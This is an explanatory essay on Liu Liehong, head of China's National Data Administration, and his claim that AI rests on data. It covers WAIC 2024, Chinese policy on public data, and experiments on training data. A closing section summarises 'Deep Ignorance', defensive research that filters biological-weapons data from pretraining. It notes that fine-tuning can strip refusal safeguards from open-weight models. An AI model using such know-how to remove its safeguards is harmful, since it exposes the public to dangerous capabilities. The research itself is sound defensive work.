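# Liu Liehong's 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Remarks on Data as the Foundation of AI

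## The speech, the conference and the press record

Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration (NDA), argues that the development of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on high-quality data, and that the state should therefore increase the supply and circulation of data for training AI models. He has said so on several dated occasions. In March 2026, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), he stated as a rule that high-quality datasets follow wherever AI develops. A July 2024 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai is also attributed to him, but no text or press report of it has surfaced. One may still exist in the archives of the NDA, Xinhua, People's Daily, Jiefang Daily, The Paper or Yicai. Until one is found, the forum, day, wording and any figures remain unknown, and his later speeches cannot establish them.

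### Liu and his agency

Liu rose through state electronics companies, held senior posts at the internet regulator and the industry ministry, and then chaired the state telecoms operator China Unicom. The government appointed him director of the NDA on 28 July 2023, three months before the agency opened. He still held the post on 31 May 2026, when he spoke at an expo about data for robots, according to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026).

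The NDA is a bureau under the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning ministry. It coordinates the building of data infrastructure and the pooling, sharing and use of data resources, and it handles planning for the digital economy. Other agencies hold most of the powers to forbid things. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, polices data security and transfers of data abroad, and it registers public chatbots. Ministries, local governments and companies hold most of the data whose use the NDA promotes, so Liu's officials have to persuade them to cooperate.

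Liu heads an agency whose whole remit is data, so he has an obvious reason to rank data high among the things AI needs. This doesn't count against his claim, but support for it has to come from outside his office.

### Data as a factor of production

Economists traditionally count land, labour and capital as factors of production, the inputs used to produce goods and services. In October 2019 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee added data to its list of factors whose contribution the market should assess and reward. The Chinese term for data as a factor of production is 数据要素 (*shuju yaosu*), which official translations often render as the rather unclear "data element".

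A factor of production has a holder, a price and a market that moves it to where it earns most. A city's bus records or a hospital's scans usually have no price or market. They accumulate as a by-product of other work and stay where they are. Treating such data as a factor of production therefore means committing to build a market for it. A week before WAIC, Fan and Zhang (2024), in *Country stepping up efforts for data reforms*, reported from Dalian that China was speeding up reforms to let the market allocate data and to put data assets on company balance sheets. A bus company that can count its records as an asset on its balance sheet has a reason to clean them up and sell access to them.

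The comparison with land is loose. Any number of firms can train models on the same records without using them up, while a field serves one farm at a time, so the case for circulation is in one respect stronger for data than for land. But data holders also have more to fear from sharing it, because nobody can take back a leaked copy. Buyers can hardly judge a dataset without seeing it, and showing it to them more or less gives them the data.

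The doctrine is older than ChatGPT, and AI training entered it as one of many uses of data. The main early document is the *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, which covers 2024 to 2026 and which the National Data Administration issued jointly with the Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry, the industry ministry and others. Under the plan, officials are to make data more plentiful and easier to access in manufacturing, farming, transport, finance, research and healthcare, chiefly by removing bureaucratic barriers to its movement. Developers are to use that data to train large models for particular sectors. The policy half of Liu's claim was therefore in writing six months before the conference, whether or not he repeated it there.

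The other half uses a formula common among Chinese officials and engineers, that AI needs algorithms, computing power and data (算法、算力、数据). "Algorithms" means a model's design and training procedure, "computing power" the chips and data centres that carry out the procedure, and "data" the material from which the model learns patterns. Wang and Zhi, two researchers at a state institute for the electronics industry, reported in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用* (2024) that the industry regards the three as the cornerstones of large models, and a shortage of training data as one reason China trails the United States. Liu credited recent progress in AI to the three together in a March 2025 talk, which the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能普惠包容发展专题研讨会* (2025) summarises. A vice-minister was still using the formula at WAIC in July 2026, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use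 will empower industries* (2026).

The formula is hard to dispute as a list of inputs, but it doesn't rank the three or specify how they trade off against each other. Arguing that the state should supply more data because AI needs data also requires assuming that data is the scarcest input, or at least that a given effort produces more progress there than the same effort spent on chips or engineers. The speakers at WAIC 2024 did not agree on whether this was true.

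### The conference

WAIC has met in Shanghai since 2018. The 2024 edition was also a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", under the theme "Governing AI for Good and for All". Its forums ran from 4 to 6 July and the exhibition a day longer, so Gong (2024) counts four days in *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC*, an article in Science and Technology Daily. Gong lists data among the topics, along with computing power, large language models and autonomous driving. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality reports 107 forums and 1,300 leading figures. Two weeks before the conference, the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality (2024) held a briefing on the preparations. The panel included officials from the city and from the foreign and industry ministries, but nobody from the NDA.

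Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on 4 July. The official readout, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), begins with a letter that President Xi Jinping had sent to the first conference, on AI's "new momentum" for economic and social development. Li's own proposals were about relations between states. The US law firm Akin summarized three of them for its clients in *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024). In the first, Li urged countries to promote joint research, cross-border data flows, and free trade in equipment and connected facilities, and to keep supply chains stable. He also called for an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development and for stronger international coordination.

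Li's remark about data reads most naturally as trade policy because it appears next to equipment and supply chains. Li was asking foreign governments to let data move between countries. Liu's claim concerns a different obstacle, which is that Chinese ministries and firms are reluctant to release their data to Chinese developers. Someone could accept either proposal without the other, so Li's speech is poor evidence for what Liu may have told the same conference.

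The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which China issued at the conference, puts more emphasis on protection. Zhou, You and colleagues (2024) stressed the wish for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and equitable in the Xinhua report *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance*. According to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), the declaration promotes joint efforts in AI's "development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so English reports use both. In the passage on *anquan*, the drafters gave special weight to data security and privacy and proposed data-protection rules that would be compatible across countries.

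Speakers at the opening plenary also brought up data mainly as a hazard. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) reported a talk by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in *以共商促共享 以善治促善智*, a page of Xinmin Evening News whose headline is the Chinese version of the conference theme. Zhou put data leaks and misuse, together with privacy and copyright, first among the public's worries about AI, ahead of deliberate misuse, bias and lost jobs. His own subject was what he called the "AI-45° law", which says that development should over the long run follow the diagonal on a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. He judged that safety was far below that line.

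At the same session, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, said he expected AI to make existing difficulties with managing data a hundred times greater. Sun (2024) used the number in the headline, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, though it looks more like a manner of speaking than a measurement. Neither man was arguing against the release of data, but a policy of wider circulation has to address their objections because it puts more copies in more hands.

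### Which input is short?

The main forum on industry dealt more directly with economics. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2024) covered it for Wenhui Daily in *打通堵点，产业化成更大增量*, whose headline refers to clearing blockages, most of which did not concern data. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, thought that China had too many models and too few uses for them. He argued that the rush to build models had wasted a great deal of computing power, and that a foundation model (a general model on which others build products) was worth nothing without applications. Zhang Ping'an of Huawei Cloud wanted computing to move from devices into the cloud. Meng Pu of the chip designer Qualcomm wanted some of it to move onto devices, and estimated that running a fifth of generative AI there would save 16 billion dollars' worth of computing resources by 2028. Andreas Weigend, a specialist in social data,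 named energy as a bottleneck.

Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, described a chain from applications to energy that did not include data. He said applications were not yet good enough for the existing models, models not good enough for the available computing power, and computing power not good enough for the available energy.

Data received more attention elsewhere at the conference. At the industry forum itself, Jing Xiandong of the payments company Ant Group complained that general models lack specialist knowledge, and described an engine that Ant and its partners had built to serve as the models' "textbooks", in effect training or reference data. A second Xinmin page, *从“顶天”“立地”到“你中有我，我中有你* (Gao and Ye, 2024), reports on a forum about AI in research, where the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science presented a platform for scientific data. The report treats the quality and scale of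 data as decisive for scientific models and describes existing databases as small, uneven and unable to exchange data with one another. The academy and its partners had used the platform to build datasets, including one with 120,000 organic molecules and more than 20 million conformations (the shapes a molecule can take) and another with over two terabytes of weather forecasts.

An AI weather model generated that second dataset, which is unusual and matters for Liu's claim. Xu Li, the head of the AI company SenseTime, argued at the industry forum that synthetic data would be very important, above all data recording advanced thinking. In his view, current large models were partly memorisers, and what little intelligence they had came from chains of reasoning in internet text. If Xu is right, opening ministries' files will not supply some of the data that AI most needs. But he added that high-quality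 data takes shape where people use AI, which fits the NDA's sector-by-sector plan fairly well. In a related argument on the same page, Zhang Ping'an said China should drop the idea that it cannot lead without the most advanced chips and instead open its many industries to AI.

The Global AI Innovation Index, released on the first day of the conference, ranked China second to the United States. Gao and Ye reported that it listed the development and use of data as one of China's weak points.

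The session closest to Liu's subject was a forum on corpora, the text and other material that developers train models on. According to Tongji SEM's *Chen Qiang* (2024), a notice from Tongji University's management school, the forum was the first of its kind in Shanghai. The notice introduces an article in which Chen, a professor at the school, argued that China generates vast amounts of data but that the quality of its corpora is uneven. Nothing connects Liu to the forum, though a speech on data supply would have suited it well.

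### What the newspapers covered

Most of the coverage focused on the premier and the exhibits. Global Times' *Premier Li calls for global AI cooperation at WAIC* (4 July 2024) and China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (5 July 2024) both reported Li Qiang's speech, and neither mentions Liu. Qiao and Huang's *千行百业齐“赴宴” 人工智能“上海高地”建设如火如荼* (2024), in the China Securities Journal, concentrated on the exhibition floor and its 45 kinds of robot, 25 of them humanoid.

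The Shanghai papers followed the forums more closely, but Liu is also missing from both Xinmin pages, which cover the plenary and the main forums, and from the Wenhui page of 6 July. Gong's English article doesn't mention him either. His absence from these four pieces is weaker evidence than it looks, because their reporters quoted company heads, scientists and investors at length but hardly any government officials apart from Li Qiang. They could easily have missed an address on data supply given at one of 107 forums.

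Foreign coverage offers even less evidence. Akin's note, a summary for clients interested in trade and regulation, covers the premier and does not show whether any foreign newspaper reported Liu's remarks.

Similar wording from that month doesn't help trace the speech either, because the idea was common at the time. An industry report released on 11 July at the closing ceremony of a different event, the China Internet Conference, described data as the "commanding height" of a new round of AI competition. CGTN's *Data becomes the commanding height of AI competition in China* (2024) covered the release. Someone who vaguely remembers a Chinese conference in July 2024 that presented data as the key to AI may well be thinking of that one.

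The policy did appear in a document released at WAIC two years later. At the 2026 conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, the NDA's parent, and other departments released an action plan for international cooperation on AI. The plan's eight areas include a larger supply of high-quality data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

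## Liu's argument in his other speeches and briefings

Reports of Liu's many speeches in 2024 contain less about AI than the claim linked to WAIC would suggest. On 25 March he addressed the China Development Forum, an annual meeting of Chinese officials and foreign business leaders in Beijing. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the session, *数字化赋能产业转型专题研讨会* (2024), he listed five strengths of China's digital economy and five tasks for the NDA. AI came up once, as an example of what plentiful data makes possible. He said China had more than 100 large models with over a billion parameters, and that specialised models were used in electronics, medicine, transport and finance. The tasks concerned data in general: property rights, wider use, infrastructure, a larger data industry and easier rules for sending data abroad. He hoped that putting public data to use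 first would encourage the use of company data.

On 26 June, eight days before WAIC opened, Liu spoke at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian. Fan and Zhang reported that he had the same concern with property rights, trading and the division of revenue. He also expected the balance-sheet reform to encourage firms to develop and trade data. Their article contains no claim by him about AI. At a press conference on 22 July, according to the State Council of China, he promised faster work on much the same policies. On 28 August he opened the big data expo in Guiyang with a plan for the data industry, which Yan and Xiang covered for Xinhua in *国家数据局从三方面系统布局培育壮大数据产业* (2024). He wanted to plan where the industry clusters, let different kinds of data firm compete fairly, and support them with research and training.

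Liu may have told WAIC that AI rests on data, but these reports from the weeks before and after the conference do not include that point. News reports are short, though, and reporters could easily have left out a remark about models.

Liu explicitly linked data to AI at a briefing on public data on 10 October 2024. The link takes up one sentence in the State Council Information Office's transcript, *国新办举行新闻发布会介绍公共数据资源开发利用有关情况实录* (2024). While listing the uses of public data, from government services to new business models, he added that data was especially vital for the development of AI.

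### The four points of March 2025

Liu gave the fullest version of his argument at the next China Development Forum, on 24 March 2025, in four points that the China Development Research Foundation summarises. He began by calling algorithms, computing power and data an "innovation triangle". He said the three develop separately but depend on one another, and that together they drive AI forward in line with scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add data and computing power. Breakthroughs in the three, he said, come at different times.

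Second, he said that a lasting supply of high-quality data is an inexhaustible source of power for AI, and that such data is becoming more fundamental and more strategic. Third, he said that AI evolves and spreads through use in particular industries, and that China offers a great deal of room for this. Finally, he said that governance for *anquan* (safety or security) and technical innovation have to advance together. He cited China's Global AI Governance Initiative and asked other countries to help steer AI in an orderly and inclusive direction.

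The triangle is hard to reconcile with the point about supply. If breakthroughs alternate, the scarce input changes over time, and the case for working on data is stronger in some years than in others. The summary doesn't record which input Liu thought was holding AI back in 2025. He did say that AI and data depend on each other, since AI was also raising the value of data. He developed this point at the Guiyang expo that August. Fan and Yang (2025), in *China looking to leverage big data as force for transformation*, quoted him as saying that AI had caused an "explosive increase in demand for data", which was driving the construction of datasets. This claim is weaker than saying AI cannot advance without state action on data, because rising demand might increase supply by itself. Liu's account of the people who hold the data explains why he thought it would not.

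### Why holders keep their data

The October 2024 briefing introduced a policy that the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had published the day before, *关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见* (2024) (opinions on speeding up the development and use of public data). The policy contains 17 measures and sets a goal of having basic rules in place by 2025 and a complete system by 2030.

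Liu told reporters that the main problem was on the supply side. He described it with three words that Chinese writers on public data often use together: 不敢, 不愿 and 不会, meaning not daring, not wanting and not knowing how. He applied them to the supply of data, new uses for it and the division of the proceeds, but didn't explain each one. An official may not dare or want to release a file because a later leak could end their career, while somebody else profits if the file proves useful.

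Duan and Li (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, give a similar diagnosis in *数据供给、流通与应用逻辑*. They trace the reluctance to vague ownership, weak protection for holders' interests, high security risks, and technology and rules that lag behind. They argue mainly from the economic properties of data. Wang, He and Zheng (2026), in *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, did case studies of local governments that were building public corpora for AI, which bear more directly on Liu's claim. They found fear, unwillingness and inability, all preceded by a failure to understand what such a corpus is. In their account, each obstacle leads to the next until the local government is stuck. Case studies can't really establish such a causal chain, and the stock phrase may have shaped the categories, but the obstacles themselves look real.

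The 2024 policy addresses each problem. To reduce fear, it promises to protect officials who experiment and to distinguish clearly between the duties of the body that manages the data and those of the operator that uses it. For the unwilling, it offers incentives and, where local governments choose, performance reviews. For those who lack the skill, it provides budgets, common standards and training. However, the measure that protects experimenters also warns against "corruption in data", meaning the use of data for private gain, and this warning may well influence nervous officials more than the promise of protection.

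Liu said another obstacle was that many firms seeking public data did not know what existed, where it was or how to get it, so the NDA would publish a register. In February 2025, according to China Daily (2025), the agency aimed to build a national registration system within the year. That June, the consultancy China Policy wrote in *government data sharing administrative regulations* that authorities were still unwilling to share data, that many businesses still did not know what was available, and that implementation was the remaining challenge.

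### Sharing, opening and authorised operation

At the October briefing, Liu's deputy, Chen Ronghui, explained the three ways to supply public data. Sharing means that government departments exchange records to improve their own work. Guangming Daily's *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged* (2025) explains that regulations that took effect on 1 August 2025 gave sharing a national legal framework. Opening means putting data online for companies and the public, provided it reveals no state secrets, personal information or trade secrets. Authorised operation is for valuable data that is too sensitive to post. A government appoints an operator, which processes the data and offers products and services made from it.

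In a Beijing speech on 3 July 2026, Liu praised the city's medical-image platform, as Zhang (2026) reported in *国家数据局局长刘烈宏* for National Business Daily. Larger hospitals there can now see one another's images, so patients no longer have to carry films between them. Liu said this saved more than 150 million yuan on film in 2025. This is sharing in the everyday sense, although the policy uses the word for government departments. Liu did not call it authorised operation, and the saving on film isn't evidence about AI.

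Suppose that a company wants the same scans to train a model that detects lung tumours. If the city chose opening, it would have to remove everything that could identify a patient and then post the files for anyone to download. Some scans might still be too revealing. With authorised operation, the city would instead:

1. take a formal decision to appoint an operator, and fix the purpose, the period, the security duties and the terms of exit;
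2. enter the scans in the public register;
3. have the operator clean and label them on a secure system;
4. let the company buy a product, such as a model trained inside that system, without receiving the scans.

At the briefing, Zhang Wang, who heads the NDA's data resources department, described the principle as making data "usable but not visible". Zhu (2024) reported in *China Aims for Comprehensive Data-Sharing System by 2030* that products for public governance and welfare are free on certain conditions, while the government guides prices for commercial ones. Chen said that charges should mainly cover costs and leave the operator a reasonable return.

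The operator could become a gatekeeper. Liu acknowledged that early trials had suffered from unclear procedures and responsibilities and too little openness, and that this could harm fair competition. The policy therefore bans monopoly agreements and requires operators to publish what they offer. Those rules would help a company that the operator has refused, but if a city gives all its data to one operator, that operator still has a monopoly on supplying it.

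The arrangement also suits some AI developers better than others. A firm can train a diagnostic model inside a hospital system, but the developer of a general language model usually wants to mix text from thousands of sources in one training run, which is hard when the data never leaves its holders. Chen's later description of authorised operation as a "useful complement" to opening, reported in *China working to boost 'authorized operation of public data'* (Fan, 2025), seems about right.

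### Datasets wherever AI goes

On 19 June 2025, while visiting two robot companies, Liu said that high-quality datasets would follow wherever "AI+" went, according to SMM's *Liu Liehong* (2025). "AI+" is the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. By 24 March 2026, when People's Daily (2026) quoted him at a press conference, he had widened the slogan from the campaign to AI in general. Xinhua's *China promotes coordinated development of data industry, artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he used it again in Guiyang in August 2026.

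Calling data the foundation of AI implies that data comes first, but the slogan puts datasets after AI. The two ideas are compatible if no one knows exactly which data an application needs until someone has tried it. Liu describes this as a "data flywheel", in which applications generate data that improves the models behind them. Xinhua reported that at an expo on 31 May 2026, he said industrial applications should drive the supply of data and asked for systematic collection from production lines, equipment and quality inspections.

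Liu extended his original argument furthest when he applied it to robots. He said at the same expo that a robot's ability to act on its own in the real world depends on visual, tactile and audio data. Government files contain very little of that, so somebody has to produce it. Xinhua's August report describes a 21-year-old in a Guiyang flat who wears a recording headset while he washes dishes and tidies up, so that robots can learn from his movements. His employer has 400 staff at its Guiyang base and 800 data collectors around the country.

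On 10 September 2026 Liu chaired a meeting on such data with JD.com, several robot companies and research institutes. According to National Business Daily's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏主持召开具身智能座谈会* (2026), the NDA committed to promoting standards in due course, guiding local data agencies and supporting firms that invest more in data. This is a much smaller role for the state than the one Liu described in October 2024. An agency can press a ministry to release existing records, but companies have to produce this kind of data and pay for it themselves.

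### Payment and formats

Payment had become a separate theme by then. In Chongqing on 5 September 2025, Liu called for a market consensus on "paying for high-quality data", according to GMT8 Press' *Liu Liehong went to Chongqing to attend the 2025 World Intelligent Industry* (2025), which suggests that buyers were not yet paying freely. The NDA included the phrase in a June 2026 plan for industry datasets, which the Securities Times excerpted alongside *国家数据局召开“完善数据相关规则 赋能人工智能创新发展”座谈会* (2026). Under the plan, government departments, state firms and model developers are to set an example by buying data and budgeting for it.

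Paying data holders gives unwilling ones a reason to supply data. It also makes data more expensive for the developers the policy is supposed to help, and small developers will feel this most. Liu comes closest to answering this when he says that everyone along the chain should share in the returns. Agreeing that data should be paid for doesn't settle how much a dataset is worth to a model, which is hard to determine.

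In his Beijing speech of 3 July 2026, Liu addressed a common technical complaint, that organisations keep data in different formats. He said that forcing every department, industry and company to store data in one format would be very expensive and, in many fields, unrealistic. He preferred that they agree on how to describe what their data means. For example, one hospital may record a patient's sex as "M" or "F" and another as 1 or 2. Both can keep their systems if each attaches a machine-readable description of its codes, which software then uses to translate between them.

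In the same speech Liu promised national standards for the format, quality and labelling of high-quality datasets. This need not contradict leaving the hospitals' own databases as they are, since the common format can apply just to the finished dataset that a developer buys. Translation still has limits, because a description of a hospital's codes can't show whether a patient smoked if the hospital never recorded it.

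According to the NDA's summary of his July speeches, which Yicai carried as *刘烈宏* (2026), Liu also offered a new remedy for scattered data, in which AI agents fetch it from separate systems as they need it. He said early results were promising. If agents do this well, some of the central data collection that officials once thought necessary will no longer be needed.

### What *anquan* refers to

Liu called for *anquan* alongside development. The word can mean security against attack or theft as well as safety from accidental harm, so only the context shows what he wanted to protect. In his first speech as director, on 10 November 2023, which Geopolitechs translated, he wanted to protect data in transit, using privacy-preserving computing and blockchain to make circulation trustworthy. Most of his later uses of the word are similar.

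| Occasion | What the passage is about | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Development Forum, March 2024 | Personal information; security assessments for data sent abroad | Data security | China Development Research Foundation |
| Dalian, June 2024 | Privacy and commercial secrets | Data security | Fan and Zhang |
| Briefing, October 2024 | Anonymised personal data; no use beyond what the government authorised | Data security and lawful use | Briefing transcript |
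| China Development Forum, March 2025 | Governance of AI; "safe development" of AI | AI governance, in general terms | China Development Research Foundation |
| Meeting with AI firms, June 2026 | Data rules suited to AI, balanced with data security | Data security and lawful use | Securities Times |

The March 2025 speech is the only one of these in which Liu clearly applied *anquan* to more than data. He said that better systems for data governance and data security would help guarantee AI's *anquan* development. The phrase could mean either that AI systems should behave safely or that the industry should grow in an orderly and lawful way. His talk of orderly, inclusive development favours the second reading. He did not explain how rules for data would produce either result.

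The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised the question of behaviour much more sharply at the same session. He called AI an alien agent that nobody can predict or trust, and pointed out that developers who distrust their human rivals still expect to trust a superintelligent machine. The summary records no reply from Liu. In the statements covered here, Liu neither gives a view on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, nor claims that better data makes a model less likely to cause harm.

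### From data to competitiveness

Liu has linked data to national competitiveness since his first weeks in office. In the November 2023 speech, which doesn't mention AI, he described data as a strategic resource in global competition. Two weeks later he told a Shanghai conference that China's advantage in data could become an advantage in economic growth, according to *Global Data Ecosystem Conference 2023* (2023). He said data improves allocation by guiding materials, talent, technology and capital to the right company. In Guiyang in August 2024 he described a narrower aim of using China's huge market and mass of data to make its data industry more competitive.

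This argument would hold even if large language models did not exist. It also depends on the diagnosis he made in October 2024, because data that holders don't dare to release gives the country no advantage. He spoke more gently to foreign executives. At the China Development Forum, he invited foreign firms to join China's data market in 2024, and in 2025 he offered those operating in China a share of the benefits.

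By March 2026, Liu was pointing to AI's growth as a sign that the policy worked. Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China’s AI surge* (2026) describes an upbeat speech at that year's forum, in which he said Chinese companies were deploying AI agents faster. People's Daily reported that the next day he took the steep rise in tokens processed by Chinese models as a sign that the supply of datasets was growing too. That doesn't follow, because token counts measure how much people use models, and a fall in prices could raise them without any new training data.

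## Experiments on training data, capability and safety

When a company releases a better model, it has usually changed the model's design, computing budget and training data together, so the improvement doesn't show how much the data contributed. Researchers can isolate the effect of the data by training several models from scratch on different corpora, with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens, and comparing their scores on the same tests.

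This work began with two public corpora from 2024, DataComp-LM (DCLM) and FineWeb. Both come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, each relied on a single program to rate pages for quality. Later teams try to outperform these two datasets.

### The same model on five corpora

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, did so in *CuraWeb*. They started with 184.9 billion documents in English and other languages that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2024. Keeping only English pages and deleting exact copies left 41.4 billion. They then removed spam, badly written pages and near-duplicates, such as salary calculators that differ only in the name of the state, which left 6.4 billion. From these they drew a corpus of two trillion tokens, favouring documents that were informative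 and covered less common subjects.

Much of the work aimed to avoid deleting too much. One standard rule discards pages with few alphabetic characters, because such pages are often garbled, but it also discards mathematics. Of the 39.1 billion documents that reached that stage, the usual rules would have kept 12.7 billion, while the revised rules kept 34.2 billion.

The team then trained a model with three billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora. The table gives the average score on ten tests and the individual scores on two of them, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The last column gives the average quality of each corpus, as rated by the team's own scoring model.

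| Corpus | Average of ten tests (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.07 | 47.16 | 8.19 | 0.521 |
| DCLM | 46.25 | 39.15 | 3.72 | 0.448 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.73 | 36.25 | 2.56 | 0.392 |
| Dolma3 | 45.30 | 40.56 | 3.80 | 0.457 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.26 | 28.02 | 3.64 | 0.610 |

CuraWeb led DCLM by 1.82 points, and by 1.95 points when the team extended both runs to a trillion tokens, so the benefit of the better data didn't fade with more training. Nearly two thirds of the lead came from MMLU and a harder version of it, while the DCLM model scored 2.6 points higher on a test of common sense. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the FineWeb-Edu model had barely learned to do the test. Some of the gap may reflect how early a small model learns the multiple-choice format.

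The last column complicates any attempt to certify data as "high-quality", because FineWeb-Edu had the best rating but produced the worst model. Li and colleagues blame its narrowness, since three subject areas make up 48.2% of it, compared with 26.5% of CuraWeb. If they are right, a dataset's value depends on what other data it is mixed with, so an agency can't measure that value by checking datasets one at a time.

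The experiment supports the part of Liu's claim about quality. It provides almost no support for the part about supply, because all five corpora draw on web text that anyone could already download, so no ministry or company had to release anything. The team did, however, rely on OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 500,000 documents, and trained its own small scoring model on those ratings.

Gains can be much larger when the alternative is raw data. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares models that handle both images and text, trained with the same computing budget on curated or uncurated data. After adjustment for answer length, curation added 16.7 percentage points of accuracy at one billion parameters, 15.6 at two billion and 21.2 at four billion. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), which uses the same design, reports gains from curation alone with up to about 150 times less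 training compute than some heavily refined models needed. These tests differ from Meituan's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but it makes sense that cleaning data helps less when the comparison data is already clean.

All of these models are very small by commercial standards. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) questions the practice of using small runs to choose data for large models, and tests a possible fix, very small learning rates, on 23 data mixtures. The learning rate sets how far a model's parameters move at each training step. Comparing datasets under the same training settings can also be unfair, because settings that suit one corpus may not suit another. The experiments are good evidence that data matters, but weaker evidence about which data a frontier developer should buy.

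### If human text runs out

The main objection to Liu's position is that human-made data will matter less from now on, even though it has mattered so far. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated the world's usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for training on it more than once. They projected that if the trends of the time continued, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on unusually large amounts of text for the models' size.

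Epoch has changed its forecast date before. Three Chinese management scholars, Li Xingteng, Feng Feng and Huang Liqiang (2025), note in *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* that its earlier forecast had the shortage of high-quality text starting as early as 2024. The date is also uncertain because the interval for the stock of text spans a factor of ten, but the reasoning behind it is fairly simple.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) puts it as a ratio:

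α = available human text ÷ text that makes best use of the computing budget

While α is above 1, developers run out of computing power before they run out of text. Under a widely used scaling rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much data. A developer with just enough text before such an increase would therefore have about 10% of what it needed afterward. It could train on the same text repeatedly, but the benefit shrinks after a few passes.

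*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes that data is the true limiting factor, which supports Liu's argument. The web grows roughly linearly, while the compute used for AI grows exponentially. The paper lists medicine, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English among the fields where data is especially scarce. Such scarcity makes unreleased data more valuable, and hospital scans are a good example. The case is weaker for ordinary administrative files, which would have to be either very numerous or very unlike the web to change α much.

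Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in Shanghai in September 2025 that AI is gradually reaching the limits of human data (China Daily, *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*, 2025). He said that training on human data transfers existing knowledge to a machine that then stops learning and can't produce generally new knowledge. He wanted AI to learn from experience, which he defined as three signals passing between an agent and the world: what it observes, what it does and what reward it gets. The data would then grow and improve as the agent became stronger. He said the full benefit would require forms of continual learning that did not yet exist.

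If Sutton is right, more human text won't fix the problem, however well it is cleaned. But he was describing a new source of data, so his argument weakens the case for opening archives more than it weakens the claim that AI depends on data. It fits well with Liu's later interest in robots, although a headset recording of someone washing dishes is still human data in Sutton's sense, because the robot that will learn from it has not yet tried anything itself.

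Synthetic data, which a model or a program generates, is another way to deal with limited training data. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports a test with two models of eight billion parameters, each limited to 10 billion tokens of original documents and 40 billion training tokens in total. One model trained on the documents four times. The other trained on them once, with added text that reasoned through the content. Both improved at a similar pace at first, but the first model then slowed down or levelled off while the second kept improving, especially at mathematics. The added reasoning partly made up for the limited supply of original documents.

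The usual reply is that such methods also need carefully made data. Li Xingteng and his co-authors cite AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from synthetic data, but warn that generated data can contain errors and bias and never fully reproduces the real world. It is useful for training only if someone ensures its quality, which is easier in some fields than others. The rules of chess determine who won, so every game comes with a correct label. No comparable rules determine whether a generated medical record is accurate, and checking it may require real records.

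That reply seems right, but it supports only part of Liu's position. Developers can write the reasoning, build the practice environments and check the results themselves. To do this well in medicine and manufacturing, they may need real data from hospitals and factories, and the state can help with that. A data agency seems unlikely to add much in mathematics or programming.

### Taking dangerous material out

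If training data shapes what a model can do, leaving some of it out should make the model less able to do harm. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests or suppress dangerous knowledge, but users can undo this within a few hundred steps of further training.

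The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. The filter worked in two stages:

1. A keyword search let through any document with fewer than two suspect terms, which cleared more than 90% of them.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could read the rest and decide which to remove.

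In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a gentler version, it applied the second stage to the final phase, and the small model let through nearly half of the flagged documents, so keywords alone evidently catch a lot of harmless biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

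The team measured the hazard with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. Picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version, in which they never saw the options side by side. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent loss. They also resisted relearning the removed material during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it.

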